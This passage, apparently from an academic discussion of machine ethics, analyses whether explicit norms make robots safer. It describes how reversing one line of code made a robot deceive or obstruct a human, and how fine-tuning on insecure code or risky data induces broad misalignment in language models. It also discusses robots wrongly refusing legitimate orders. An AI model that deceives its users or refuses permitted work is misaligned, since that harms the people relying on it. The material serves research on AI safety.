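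| Robot's action | Where the human ends up | Ethical | Competitive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.97 | −0.08 |
| Walk to correct button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |
| Walk to wrong button | Half a metre short of it, if the robot gets there first | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to correct button | Correct button | 0.999 | 0.97 | −0.999 |
| Point to wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.97 | −0.08 |

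The ethical robot's best action is to point to the correct button, while the competitive robot's best action is to walk there itself. The aggressive robot has three equally good options, and the human loses in all of them. In each version, the totals for the best and worst actions differ by about 0.92, so the layer intervenes.

The real robots behaved accordingly:

| Version | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
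|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Robot does nothing, and she wins | Robot points to the correct button; she changes course and wins |
| Competitive | Robot goes to the correct button and blocks her | Robot goes to the correct button and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | Robot points to the wrong button; she changes course and loses | Robot does nothing, and she loses |

The competitive robot at least wins something for itself or its owner. The aggressive robot gains nothing, and never goes to the correct button.

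### What the score measures

The formula has some odd consequences, probably because it came from an earlier study. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used it with the same kind of robots, with *d* as the distance from a dangerous place. It made sense there because a person far from danger is safe, but a player can be far from the wrong button without having won. If the robot blocked her half a metre short of the correct button, she could still be about a metre from the wrong one and score 0.999, the same as for winning.

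The ethical robot's good behavior therefore depends partly on how the layer breaks ties. When the human is already heading for the correct button, doing nothing and pointing to that button both score 0.999 for her, and getting in her way could score almost the same. The robot did nothing, as a considerate assistant would, but the formula doesn't explain that choice, and Vanderelst and Winfield don't say how the layer made it.

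The 0.2 threshold also has no effect in the ethical and aggressive versions. The robot can always point to either button, and the layer scores each option as if the human will obey, so the best and worst totals are always far apart. The threshold did matter in the earlier study. If the human had ordered the robot to go somewhere dangerous and was herself safe, only her score counted, and it was the same whatever the robot did, so the layer did not interfere with the order.

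These oddities don't affect the main result. The three versions behaved very differently, and only one line of code had changed.

### The argument from shared capability

Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising". They think it follows from what a robot needs in order to be helpful:

1. To help someone, a robot must predict the effects of its actions, which requires a model of what she wants and what she will do.
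2. The same predictions and the same model can serve to harm her or compete with her.
3. So anyone who builds a robot that can help in this way makes it easy to build one that harms.

Premise 1 is true of Walter, who has to know that you dislike losing money and will probably follow his advice. It is less true of simpler robots. The Andersons' medicine reminder cannot predict how a patient will react, yet reversing its rule could make it stay silent when a confused patient refuses her heart drug. A robot can therefore become dangerous without understanding its user, although understanding her gives it more ways to do harm. Vanderelst and Winfield expect future ethical robots to need a basic grasp of people's weaknesses and emotions, which would also be useful for manipulating them.

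Premise 2 applies to people too. A nurse who knows what frightens a patient can use that knowledge to calm him or to terrorise him, yet nobody concludes that nurses should know less about their patients. Unlike a nurse, though, a robot can be switched from helping to harming by changing a sign in its code, and the same change can be made to every robot running that code at once.

The conclusion is about how easy it is to build a harmful robot, but the first two premises show only that a helpful robot has most of the parts a harmful one would need. Those parts might be hard to redirect. The experiment shows that redirecting them is easy in one particular design. It doesn't show whether ethical robots would do more harm than good overall, which depends on how often people would corrupt them and on what robots would do otherwise.

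### A very obedient human

The proxy human always did what the robot suggested, so the layer's predictions about her were correct. But this also made the aggressive robot look more powerful than it would be with a real person, who would probably stop trusting an assistant that kept losing her money.

The aggressive robot's behaviour reveals the correct button. It points when the player is heading for the correct button and does nothing when she is heading for the wrong one. A player who noticed this could carry on whenever the robot pointed, switch whenever it didn't, and win every round. To exploit her for long, the robot would have to be honest most of the time and mislead her only when the stakes were high. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that a dishonest manufacturer would use much subtler behaviour than they did.

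The experiment was also small, with traces from three runs in each of the six conditions. That matters less than it would in a study of how often something happens, because a few successful runs are enough to show that a one-line change *can* reverse the robot's behaviour. A few runs with real people, who hesitate and get suspicious, would have been more informative than a hundred more in the same arena.

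A bigger limitation is that Vanderelst and Winfield didn't have to break into the robot. They had written the code and knew which line to change. An intruder would first have to get access to the robot, find the line in software that may be compiled, and install the altered version without anyone noticing. One reader of Winfield's post asked whether the change would really be so easy in compiled code. The experiment doesn't show whether it would be, because it covers only the last step of an attack. A dishonest manufacturer would need only that step, since it already has access to the code.

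### Would separate norms be harder to reverse?

The one-line change works because a single number combines everything the robot is designed to take into account. In their earlier study, Vanderelst and Winfield noted that an ethical layer could instead give a yes-or-no verdict on each action and rule out the inadmissible ones.

Suppose the layer had a separate, hard prohibition against pointing to a button known to be wrong. Putting the minus sign in the scoring line would then do much less harm. When the human headed for the correct button, every action still open to the robot would leave her about equally far from the wrong one. The totals would be nearly equal, so the layer would not intervene and she would win. When she headed for the wrong button, the robot would let her lose. If she chose at random, she would win about half the time, as she would with no assistant.

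It would not stop the competitive robot, which never points but gets to the button first. That would take another prohibition, against blocking the person the robot is supposed to help. The designers would also need to add a duty to warn her when she is about to lose, since prohibitions alone allow the robot to stand and watch.

Anyone who can edit the scoring line may also be able to delete the prohibitions. The attack would then take three edits instead of one, which is only slightly harder. Hard prohibitions offer more protection if the attacker can't reach them. Another reader of the 2016 post suggested putting some of the ethics on a separate processor wired directly to the motors. This processor would stop the robot if it predicted harm to a human nearby. Several such "ethical firewalls" would have to agree before the robot acted.

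This seems promising for preventing collisions, since a separate processor with its own sensors can detect a person in the way. It seems less likely to prevent deception. To identify pointing left as a lie, the processor needs data on which button is correct, and it will probably get that data from the system the attacker has already corrupted.

A third suggestion was to combine the scores for ethics and effectiveness, so that reversing the result would make the robot ineffective as well as unethical. This is ingenious, but it only protects against reversing the score. The competitive robot came from replacing the human's score with the robot's own, and a competent attacker would do something similar.

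Winfield later worked with Bremner, Dennis and other colleagues on a layer that keeps its norms separate, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They dropped the single total because it was difficult for people to understand and for software to check. The new layer records five separate measures for each possible task, including the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger and how far the robot has to walk. It then compares the tasks using ranked rules based on Asimov's laws, and walking distance counts only if the laws don't decide between tasks.

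Adding scores into a single total can hide problems even from the people who designed the system. In one test for their earlier study, Vanderelst and Winfield sent two proxy humans towards two dangerous places and had the robot's ethical layer add up the scores for both. They had not foreseen that the robot would go to stop the slower one, who was further from danger, and leave the one in more urgent need.

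With separate rules, engineers can use software to prove that each of the layer's possible decisions follows the ranking, as Bremner and colleagues did. Their design also has an "ethical black box" that logs the layer's information and decisions. Neither feature stops tampering. Someone could still, perhaps with a single edit, reverse the comparison in the first rule so that the robot preferred tasks that brought the human *closer* to danger. But the altered rule would fail the proof if anyone ran it again, and the change might show up in the log, unless the intruder had altered that too.

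### Three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong

The 2018 paper describes three risks, in increasing order of seriousness.

A manufacturer could build unethical behaviour into a robot to exploit naive or vulnerable users or to gain an advantage over competitors. Vanderelst and Winfield mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the company's diesel cars had software that cheated in pollution tests. They see no technical remedy, but they think the damage to a company's reputation if it were caught would be a significant deterrent. They also think standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, would help. Volkswagen also had a reputation to lose, so the deterrent doesn't always work.

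If users or support engineers can change a robot's ethics settings, they may choose bad ones, deliberately or by mistake. Vanderelst and Winfield say the best protection is to hard-code the ethics where neither group can access them.

Sealing the rules makes them harder to adapt. Their earlier paper listed adaptability as an advantage of a separate ethical layer, because different users might need or prefer different settings. A hospital, for example, may want to change when a medicine robot alerts the doctor without sending the robot back to the factory. Sealed rules protect patients from a careless engineer, but they also mean the manufacturer's mistakes take longer to fix. A compromise would be to let users choose settings only within limits the manufacturer sets, much as the wheelchair hands over its controls but takes them back before a collision.

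Hackers could tamper even with hard-coded ethics, a risk that Vanderelst and Winfield consider by far the most serious. Security researchers had already shown they could hack cars. In the "nightmare scenario", somebody changes the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars and turns them into weapons. Robots without explicit ethics can be hacked too, but the 2018 paper claims that they are far harder to weaponise, because a few rules govern the behaviour of a robot with explicit ethics.

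### Encryption, tickets and stolen keys

To guard against hackers, Vanderelst and Winfield considered protecting the rules with strong encryption and having the robot check its rules with a secure server. In his 2016 post, Winfield wrote that the server would issue a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which the robot would need in order to switch on its ethical functions.

In the preprint, a failed check disables the whole robot, while in the 2018 paper it disables only the ethical layer and the robot keeps running. Neither response is safe for every robot. A shell-game assistant can switch itself off, but a car that did so in the fast lane would be a hazard. The car could safely keep running without its ethical layer if it had good brakes and ordinary safety systems. But if a care robot's ethical layer was the only thing that made it report a dangerous refusal, an attacker could stop it from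 reporting by cutting its connection.

Authentication can confirm that a robot has the approved rules, but not that those rules are good. If the manufacturer runs the server, the check gives no protection against a dishonest manufacturer. The server is also an attractive target, since anyone who took control of it might be able to approve bad rules for every robot that relied on it.

Vanderelst and Winfield admit that determined hackers might steal the encryption or authentication keys. They conclude that engineering cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots, and that regulation and legislation will be needed. They also insist that human beings are always responsible for a robot's behaviour, even if the robot has explicit ethics.

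### Winfield changes his mind

Winfield was a sceptic about ethical robots before he became an enthusiast. In *Ethical robots*, he credits his long-term collaborator Michael Fisher with doggedly persuading him that it was worth thinking about how to build them. He still supported them in August 2016, after seeing the results of the shell-game experiment. In a post that month, he wrote that the benefits "far outweigh the risks" and that for some applications, such as driverless cars, "we may have no choice". His answer to hacking was to make it impossible. The preprint likewise advocated ethical robots while calling for laws to prevent their misuse.

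By February 2018, Winfield was much less confident. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield (2018) recalled his earlier view and added, "Now I'm not so sure." He thought that even with strong ethical governance, the risk of unscrupulous people compromising a robot's ethics raised very serious doubts about putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots. His example was driverless cars, which he had cited two years earlier as robots that might need to make ethical decisions.

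The experiment can't explain this change, because it was the same experiment both times. In 2016 he treated protecting a robot's rules as a problem that a well-established technology could solve, but by 2018 he doubted that any technology could. The later view may well be more realistic, but it is a judgment about computer security, and an experiment with two Naos in an arena provides no evidence about how hard it is to hack a car.

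His doubts were also narrower than the title of his post suggests. They were about real-world robots that could endanger people, and he continued to work on ethical layers in the laboratory with Bremner and colleagues. In a footnote he added that designers must still make every robot *implicitly* ethical, by minimising the harm it could do. Leaving out explicit norms is safer only if a robot without them is harder to turn against people, and the experiment did not include such a robot.

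## Whether robots without explicit norms are harder to misuse

Defenders of explicit norms have a reply to the shell-game experiment. People can misuse a robot without norms too, and such a robot has no moral reason to refuse. The argument goes like this:

1. To misuse a robot, a person needs a robot that can do the harm and some way to direct it.
2. A robot without explicit norms can be both capable and easy to direct.
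3. So leaving out the norms closes no route to misuse.
4. Explicit norms would let the robot refuse some harmful orders.
5. So leaving them out removes an obstacle to misuse and gains nothing in return.

The argument combines points from several people. Erica Neely gives the clearest short statement of the first half in her part of Poulsen and colleagues: "Almost any object can be misused." She points out that someone could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a person's head, yet nobody demands that all objects be light. Step 4 comes from a reason for building artificial moral agents that van Wynsberghe and Robbins present in order to reject, and Neely rejects it too. She thinks it is unreasonable to require robots to be free from misuse, so she calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral ones.

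Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, which show only that leaving out explicit norms keeps other routes to misuse open. Leaving them out also closes one route, because someone could misuse a robot by reversing its norms. Whether robots without explicit norms are harder to misuse overall depends on whether the norms would prevent more misuse than they would make possible.

### As easily, and as badly?

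People on both sides tend to run three claims together:

- People can misuse robots that have no explicit norms.
- They can do it as easily as with robots that have them.
- The misuse does as much harm.

Winfield accepts the first claim and denies the second. In 2018, Vanderelst and Winfield called explicitly ethical robots "uniquely vulnerable" to attack because a small number of rules governs their behaviour. A year later, in his part of Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield still described those few lines of code as a single point of vulnerability. But he now called the robots "unusually vulnerable", because it would be so dangerous if someone compromised the rules. That reason supports denying the third claim rather than the second, since the danger makes the robots a more attractive target but doesn't make their rules easier to compromise.

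The medicine robot is a useful test of the second claim. Its norm-free version alerts the doctor at a patient's third refusal. If someone changes "third" to "three-hundredth", or changes the doctor's phone number, no patient's refusal will reach her. Either change takes one edit, the same as reversing a norm. Many machines without norms have one or two settings that control most of what matters.

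The consequences do differ. If the norm-free robot stopped sending alerts, the doctor would probably wonder why. If someone reversed the explicit robot's rule, it would keep sending alerts, but about vitamins and clear-headed patients, and it would not report a confused patient's refusal of her heart drug. So in this example Winfield is wrong about how easy the misuse is but has a point about the harm.

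There is a better argument for his view. An attacker who takes over the steering of a car without norms still has to find someone to hit and drive the car there. A car with reversed norms would look for victims by itself, and so would every other car running the same code.

This is a real difference, but it comes from the car's ability to predict what people will do and pursue a goal that involves them. In the shell game, the ethical layer made all the predictions about the human, so removing it would have removed them too. A driverless car has to predict pedestrians' movements just to avoid them, whether or not it has any norms. A fairer experiment would have included a version of Walter that made the same predictions but had no ethical score and pursued whatever goal its owner gave it. A swindler could have told that robot to make the player lose, without changing any code. People have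 already manipulated robots that run on language models into carrying out harmful instructions.

Winfield's denial is therefore plausible for robots with narrow jobs, such as vacuum cleaners, which have no model of people for anyone to exploit. It is much less plausible for general-purpose robots that take goals in ordinary language.

### Bad code and bad advice

A robot can also have values that nobody wrote down as norms. Developers train a neural network to behave acceptably, and what it learns is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. Such a robot might seem hard to corrupt, because no line of code states a norm that someone could reverse.

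Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests otherwise. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on a narrow set of examples, to write code with security holes. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that they observed misalignment in 20% of the answers to eight selected questions and 6% of the answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure better indicates how far the change had spread, because researchers can select questions that show the effect strongly.

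Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the faulty code alone did not cause it. One explanation is that the model infers from its training examples what sort of author it is supposed to be. Someone who quietly hands over unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, unlike someone who provides it for a security course.

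Other kinds of narrow training have similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned responses rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. To repair the model, the researchers adjusted its internal activity towards honesty as it ran. This raised its honesty above the original level but reduced the misaligned rate only to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. Engineers who had kept a copy of the old weights could go back to it, but they would first have to notice the problem.

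The *Persona Subspace* study bears most directly on Winfield's argument. The researchers looked in a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for a small set of directions in its internal activity that carried the misalignment. These directions existed before the fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked them throughout the fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 0% instead of 27.7%. When they amplified the directions in a model that had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning, the rate rose with the amount of amplification and reached 45.4%.

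Winfield worried that, with explicit norms, a lot of behaviour depends on a small part of the system. In this model, that was also true of values that nobody had written as rules. Finding a few directions in a network takes far more skill than finding a line headed "ethical score", but an attacker wouldn't need to find them, because training on bad examples can change the behaviour without anyone knowing where in the network the change happens.

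The same thing could happen by accident. Suppose a hospital retrains its care robots on records from a ward where nurses routinely skipped a safety check. The hospital would expect the robots to skip that check, but might not expect them to start giving worse advice about something else. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules to see whether a model could learn a narrow task without the broader damage. No strong run learned the task as well and stayed better aligned in general. But they could partly predict from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly. This might help testers decide where to look.

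The exact rates warrant caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect holds across model families and sizes, and even when fine-tuning trains only a tiny add-on to the model. But it also reports that the measured rate shifts substantially when the same answers are scored by a different judge or with a different threshold. A single rate also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so some "misaligned" answers may come from a model that has become worse at answering. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

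These experiments also tested language models' answers, not robots' actions. If 6% of a model's answers are reckless, it doesn't necessarily follow that 6% of a robot's movements would be, particularly if the robot has force limits and collision sensors that work independently of the model. An attacker also needs to be able to retrain the model, which a burglar with only hand tools can't do.

### Four robots

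How easy a robot is to misuse depends a good deal on who is trying to misuse it. The table compares four types of robot, assuming that all are equally capable and that the two with norms apply them reliably.

| Robot | Who could misuse it | What they must change | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient tool without norms | Anyone who can give it orders | Nothing | Only from the harm itself or a record of the orders |
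| Learned controller, with values in its weights | Anyone who can retrain it, or who finds a harmful order it accepts | The weights, or nothing | Perhaps, if someone tests the right situations |
| Robot with editable norms | Anyone who can reach its settings or deceive it | One rule, or the facts it receives | Yes, if someone reads the rule; false facts are harder to spot |
| Robot with protected norms | Its manufacturer, an intruder with stolen keys, or anyone who can deceive it | The rule and its protection, or the facts it receives | As above, but an outsider may not have permission to read the rule |

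A robot that simply obeys orders is the easiest to misuse, because its owner only has to tell it to do harm. But it does harm only when ordered to, and it stops when the orders stop. A robot with corrupted norms or a badly retrained network will keep doing harm on its own while its owner believes it is working normally.

Deception appears in both rows for robots with norms because people can exploit a norm without altering it. Winfield mentions in Poulsen and colleagues' paper that people could "game" a moral robot by tricking it into misbehaving. A relative who wanted an elderly woman to miss her heart drug could tell the medicine robot that she was clear-headed when she wasn't. The robot would then respect her refusal to take the drug, as its norm required, even if the norm were encrypted.

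The last column depends on what Olson, in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, calls *inspectability*, which is how far people can examine a model's internal state and find the true path from its input to its output. Olson distinguishes this from explainability, which is how far the model can give readable justifications for its output. A learned controller might give fluent justifications and still be very hard to inspect. Its manufacturer could easily check whether the file of weights had changed by comparing it with an approved copy. But if the change came from an official update, the comparison wouldn't show whether the new weights were worse. If the update changes a written norm, a person can at least read it.

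Protecting explicit norms works best against misuse by owners and casual intruders, and worst against misuse by a dishonest manufacturer. Leaving the norms out does nothing to stop such a manufacturer either, because it also writes the rest of the robot's code.

### Robots that refuse orders

The defenders' argument also depends on step 4, the claim that norms let a robot refuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take their example from *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 film in which a retired cat burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. An obedient tool would help him, but a robot with a norm against stealing might refuse.

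Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz worked on robots of this kind in *"Sorry, I can't do that"* (2015), a paper on how a robot could appropriately reject directives. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, have since extended an architecture from Scheutz's group with a procedure for ambiguous orders. It works as follows:

1. The robot lists each thing the order could mean.
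2. It makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and simulates carrying out each meaning there, so that nothing happens in reality.
3. It rules out any meaning that would require a forbidden action or lead through a forbidden state. It also rules out any that it can't carry out, for instance because it doesn't know how or because something it needs is missing. It records the reasons.
4. If no meaning is left, it refuses and gives its reasons. If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant that one and gets on with it. If several are left, it asks which one the person meant.

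A robot with a good norm can weaken that norm in the people around it by consulting it too late. Robots that can ask for clarification usually do so before any moral reasoning. Told to punch "the student" when there are two students, such a robot asks whether the speaker means Alice or Bob. If the answer is Alice, it refuses because punching Alice is forbidden, which suggests that punching Bob would have been allowed. In earlier studies, people who had watched exchanges like this were more likely to think that the robot would consider the act permissible. They also judged the act itself more permissible than before. Jackson and Williams tested their procedure with human participants and found evidence that it reduces both effects.

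The procedure checks what the speaker wants done and applies the same prohibitions whoever is speaking. This helps against misuse, because an intruder gains nothing by impersonating the owner. Jackson and Williams admit that people sometimes give robots malicious orders, and mention that researchers have observed children spontaneously abusing robots. They still let the robot assume that the speaker intended the acceptable meaning when an order has one, because the robot has already ruled out the forbidden meanings.

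However, the robot will refuse a harmful order only if its list prohibits the act and it understands the situation well enough to recognize that. A burglar can ask it to carry a bag or open a window without mentioning burglary, and each order seems innocent if the robot doesn't know that the house is someone else's. The procedure also doesn't protect against someone who can edit the list.

Robots can also refuse orders without explicit norms. A lock can block an action, and training can teach a language model to turn down harmful requests. Locks only cover cases that their designers foresaw, and fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse. But step 5 of the argument is still too strong, because leaving out explicit norms removes only one kind of obstacle to misuse. The advantage of explicit norms is that they can cover orders nobody foresaw and can let the robot give a reason that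 the person can argue with.

### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's main objection is that a robot that refuses orders restricts people's freedom, often when it isn't clear that anyone is misusing the robot. In their example, an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They ask whether the person misuses the robot by making it contribute to poor health if it fetches the wine, or whether it is a good robot because it did as it was told. They say that anyone who wants robots involved in such decisions must be very clear about how to tell a good robot from a bad one.

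The defenders' replies suggest that they have a point. Formosa and Ryan say that a human relative should usually fetch the wine, out of respect for the woman's autonomy, though it depends on things like how drunk she is. Poulsen says that a care robot should always put wellbeing ahead of pleasure, which suggests that it should not fetch the wine. The Andersons would follow the doctor's instructions. If the doctor has asked to be told when the patient drinks more than a set amount, because drinking that much could be a sign of depression or interfere with the patient's medicine, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the glass.

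Neely thinks whether a robot should bring the wine depends on what the robot is for. A person who accepts a robot to look after their health has agreed to some paternalism, so a care robot should probably refuse. But patients can also withdraw from treatment, and in palliative care the wine might do more good than harm. A general household robot should bring it. She compares such a robot to the grabbers people use to reach high shelves, which work the same way on a sock as on a syringe of heroin.

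The defenders give at least three different answers to a question about a glass of wine, partly because they imagine different patients. Neely's answer is the most helpful, because buyers who don't want a robot that comments on their drinking can choose the other kind. But it requires the robot's purpose to be clear, and a general-purpose home robot may act as a nurse one hour and a waiter the next.

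The wine is also a poor example of misuse, since it could harm only the person asking for it. People disagree much less about an order to hurt or rob someone else. Designers could avoid most of the argument by having robots refuse orders that endanger other people and letting adults take their own risks.

The breathalyser case shows that even this narrower rule can go badly wrong. A drunk driver does endanger others, but the woman fleeing her violent partner needs the car to start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say a deontologist, who judges acts by duties rather than results, would keep the engine off because nobody should drive after drinking. A utilitarian might start it to save her life, though the calculation would change if she then crashed and harmed two other people. Poulsen replies that nobody should make a breathalyser a moral agent, because it would face choices where either option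 could cause harm. But a lock that stops every drunk driver would strand her too, so this doesn't avoid the dilemma.

She needs a way to override the refusal. If she used it, the car could start, limit its speed and call the police. An override would help whether the refusal came from a norm or a lock. It would also make the system easier to abuse, since any drunk driver could use it, but the call to the police would deter most of them.

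Wrongful refusals could also be very common. As an invented example, suppose one order in a thousand is an attempt at misuse, and a robot refuses 90% of those but mistakenly refuses 2% of legitimate orders. Out of 100,000 orders, it would stop 90 of the 100 harmful ones and refuse about 2,000 harmless ones. That might be acceptable if the harmful orders were for burglaries and the mistakes meant only that someone had to rephrase a request, but it would be intolerable if many of the mistakes were like the breathalyser's.

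A robot's ability to refuse also gives power to whoever writes its norms. A manufacturer could have its robots refuse repairs by rival firms and call this a safety rule. This would harm its customers even though nobody had hacked the robots and they followed their norms perfectly.

### Owners and intruders

Explicit norms mostly help against people who can give a robot orders but can't rewrite it. They create a new opportunity for people who can. Ignoring wrongful refusals for the moment, they reduce harm overall if:

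harm from the orders they stop > added chance of an attack on the norms × harm from that attack

In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 home robots, owners give 200 dangerous orders a year, each of which would injure one person, and the norms stop 150 of them. An attack that reversed the norms of the whole fleet would injure 10,000 people. On average, the norms prevent more injuries than they cause if they add less than 1.5 percentage points (150 ÷ 10,000) to the yearly chance of such an attack. Only the added chance counts, because someone could also attack a fleet without norms. Vanderelst and Winfield don't estimate this added chance.

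The answer could easily differ between robots. Norms look worthwhile for a home robot that takes many orders from whoever is in the room and has no network connection through which a remote attack could reach a whole fleet. They look less worthwhile for driverless cars. Passengers choose the destination but can't normally order the car to run someone over, so a refusal would prevent little misuse, while a single attack could reach every connected car of the same model. The driverless car was Winfield's own example of a robot that perhaps shouldn't have explicit ethics, and is probably the best example he could have chosen.

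## How explicit norms open a robot's judgments to criticism

Whether or not its norms prevent misuse, a robot will sometimes make bad decisions, and somebody will have to put them right. Defenders of explicit norms think the norms make this much easier, because other people can see a stated norm, argue about it and change it. A robot's judgment is *criticisable* in this sense if it meets three conditions:

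1. People can identify the norm behind the judgment.
2. They can trace how the robot applied the norm to the case.
3. If someone's objection succeeds, it can change what the robot does later.

An explicit norm doesn't have to be good to open a robot's judgments to criticism. "Always do what the landlord wants" would be a terrible norm for a care robot, but anyone who read it could see what was wrong with it. People outside the manufacturer can criticise the norm only if they can read it.

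### Four hours is too long

Suppose a confused patient refuses her heart drug at 9.00, and a robot that uses the Andersons' rule alerts the doctor at 13.00. Her daughter, who thinks this is far too late, can identify the norm by reading the rule, which requires the robot to alert the doctor as soon as a refusal that is not fully autonomous leads to any harm. She can also trace how the robot applied the norm if it recorded the doctor's estimate that considerable harm would occur within eight hours, which put the first harm that counts at four hours after the refusal.

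She can now object to a specific part of the robot's reasoning. She may think the harm comes faster than the doctor estimated. If the doctor agrees and changes eight hours to four, the robot will send the next such alert at 11.00. Or she may accept the estimate but object to the rule, because a robot should call for help before any harm begins. This is a good moral objection, and accepting it means rewriting the rule for every medicine. The patient may object that she was never muddled, in which case the robot needs a better way of telling when someone is.

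People can also read and change the fixed rule that alerts the doctor at the third refusal. But if a patient is tired of calls about her vitamins, changing "third" to "sixth" would also delay the alert about her heart drug. If she asks why the number was three, someone will have to find the person who chose it. A neural network trained on judged cases is even harder to criticise, because it has no stated norm to read.

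### What people expect of one another

The psychologist Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), divide moral competence into five elements:

- **A system of norms.**
- **A moral vocabulary**, for representing norms and talking about them.
- **Moral cognition and affect**, which covers noticing violations, judging who is to blame and any accompanying emotion.
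- **Moral decision making and action.**
- **Moral communication**, which includes criticising others and justifying or excusing one's own conduct.

The list describes what ordinary people expect of each other, and Malle and Scheutz don't claim that it captures "true" moral competence. Norms come first because the other elements depend on them. Malle and Scheutz expect people to treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and at least one other element.

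They think the most important social function of morality is to let people regulate each other's behaviour, and that this requires communication. A robot that has done harm must therefore be able to give the right kind of answer. People will want a justification if it meant to do what it did, and a cause if it was an accident. Suppose a care robot knocks over a patient's walking frame. If it did so to keep her away from the stairs, its critics should look at its norms, but if its arm slipped, they should look at its motors. The robot can only tell them which it was if it keeps a record of what it planned.

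Malle and Scheutz also argue that blame gives the person blamed a reason not to repeat the offence, so blaming a robot would regulate its behaviour only if the robot could take the blame into account next time. This requirement is close to the third condition for criticisability, but a robot that can't learn could still meet that condition if an engineer edited its norms.

However, they also describe human norms as heavily dependent on context, continually changing and varying in importance between situations. A robot with norms like these might get on very well with people but be hard to hold to account. By the time the daughter complained about Monday's norm, the robot might have replaced it, so its makers would need to keep a dated copy of every version.

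Scheutz bases his case for explicit ethical agents on the same picture of human reasoning. A human nurse who couldn't reach the supervisor might give the patient in agony a painkiller and justify breaking the rule afterwards. Scheutz thinks people do this by reasoning with explicit obligations, norms and values, and that robots will have to do something similar. He adds that in his group's studies, people accepted a robot disobeying orders for the sake of a team's goal as long as it justified doing so. This is encouraging, but it shows only that people found the justifications acceptable, and they might also have accepted a bad excuse that sounded plausible.

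### Why imitation is a poor test

A "moral Turing test" would assess a robot's morals by having a judge play Turing's imitation game with moral questions. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that this is not enough for an ethical evaluation. They prefer verification, which requires designers to make the system's behaviour transparent and to represent explicitly how it bases decisions on norms.

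A machine could pass such a test by repeating common prejudices, or fail it by being more consistent than any human. Its answers to a judge may also have little to do with how it treats a patient. Even if the daughter learned that the medicine robot had passed, she wouldn't know why it waited four hours.

Accountable design lets people find out how a robot decides, but they still have to judge whether that is a good way to decide. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a robot can be transparent and still behave badly.

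### How a robot can argue for its choice

The Andersons' more recent care robot shows what a traceable judgment looks like in detail. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, take the case of a patient who has just refused her medicine. The robot decides what to do in four steps:

1. **Perceive.** It fills in ten yes-or-no facts. Here it is time for the medicine, the robot has reminded her, she has refused and its battery is full. The other six facts are false.
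2. **Score.** A decision tree, built from an ethicist's examples, scores six possible actions on seven duties. A score of 1 means that the action satisfies the duty somewhat and 2 that it satisfies it a great deal, while −1 and −2 stand for violations.
3. **Compare.** The robot compares the actions in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses. A program derived the clauses from cases in which ethicists agreed which of two actions was better.
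4. **Act.** It does whatever comes first in the resulting order.

The scores in this case are as follows, leaving out two duties on which every action scores 0:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer now | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
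| Charge its battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage her | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind her again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Each clause sets a minimum difference for each duty. One action beats another if, for at least one clause,

score of first action − score of second action ≥ the clause's minimum, for every duty

Clause 7, for instance, requires the first action to be at least 1 better at preventing harm. It may be up to 1 worse on commitments and up to 2 worse on doing good, but no worse at preventing immobility (one of the duties left out of the table). Warning beats charging under this clause because it is 2 better on harm and equal on the other three. Warning also beats notifying under clause 5, because it intrudes less on her autonomy and is otherwise equal, so the robot warns her.

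This robot had an explicit principle from the start, but it couldn't explain its choices because much of the knowledge it used to make them was implicit. Liao and colleagues fixed this by translating that knowledge into arguments. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour, which assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty, so they get no argument. Whenever a clause of the principle ranks one action above another, the robot adds an argument that attacks the assumption in the lower-ranked action's argument. The robot accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat all its attackers.

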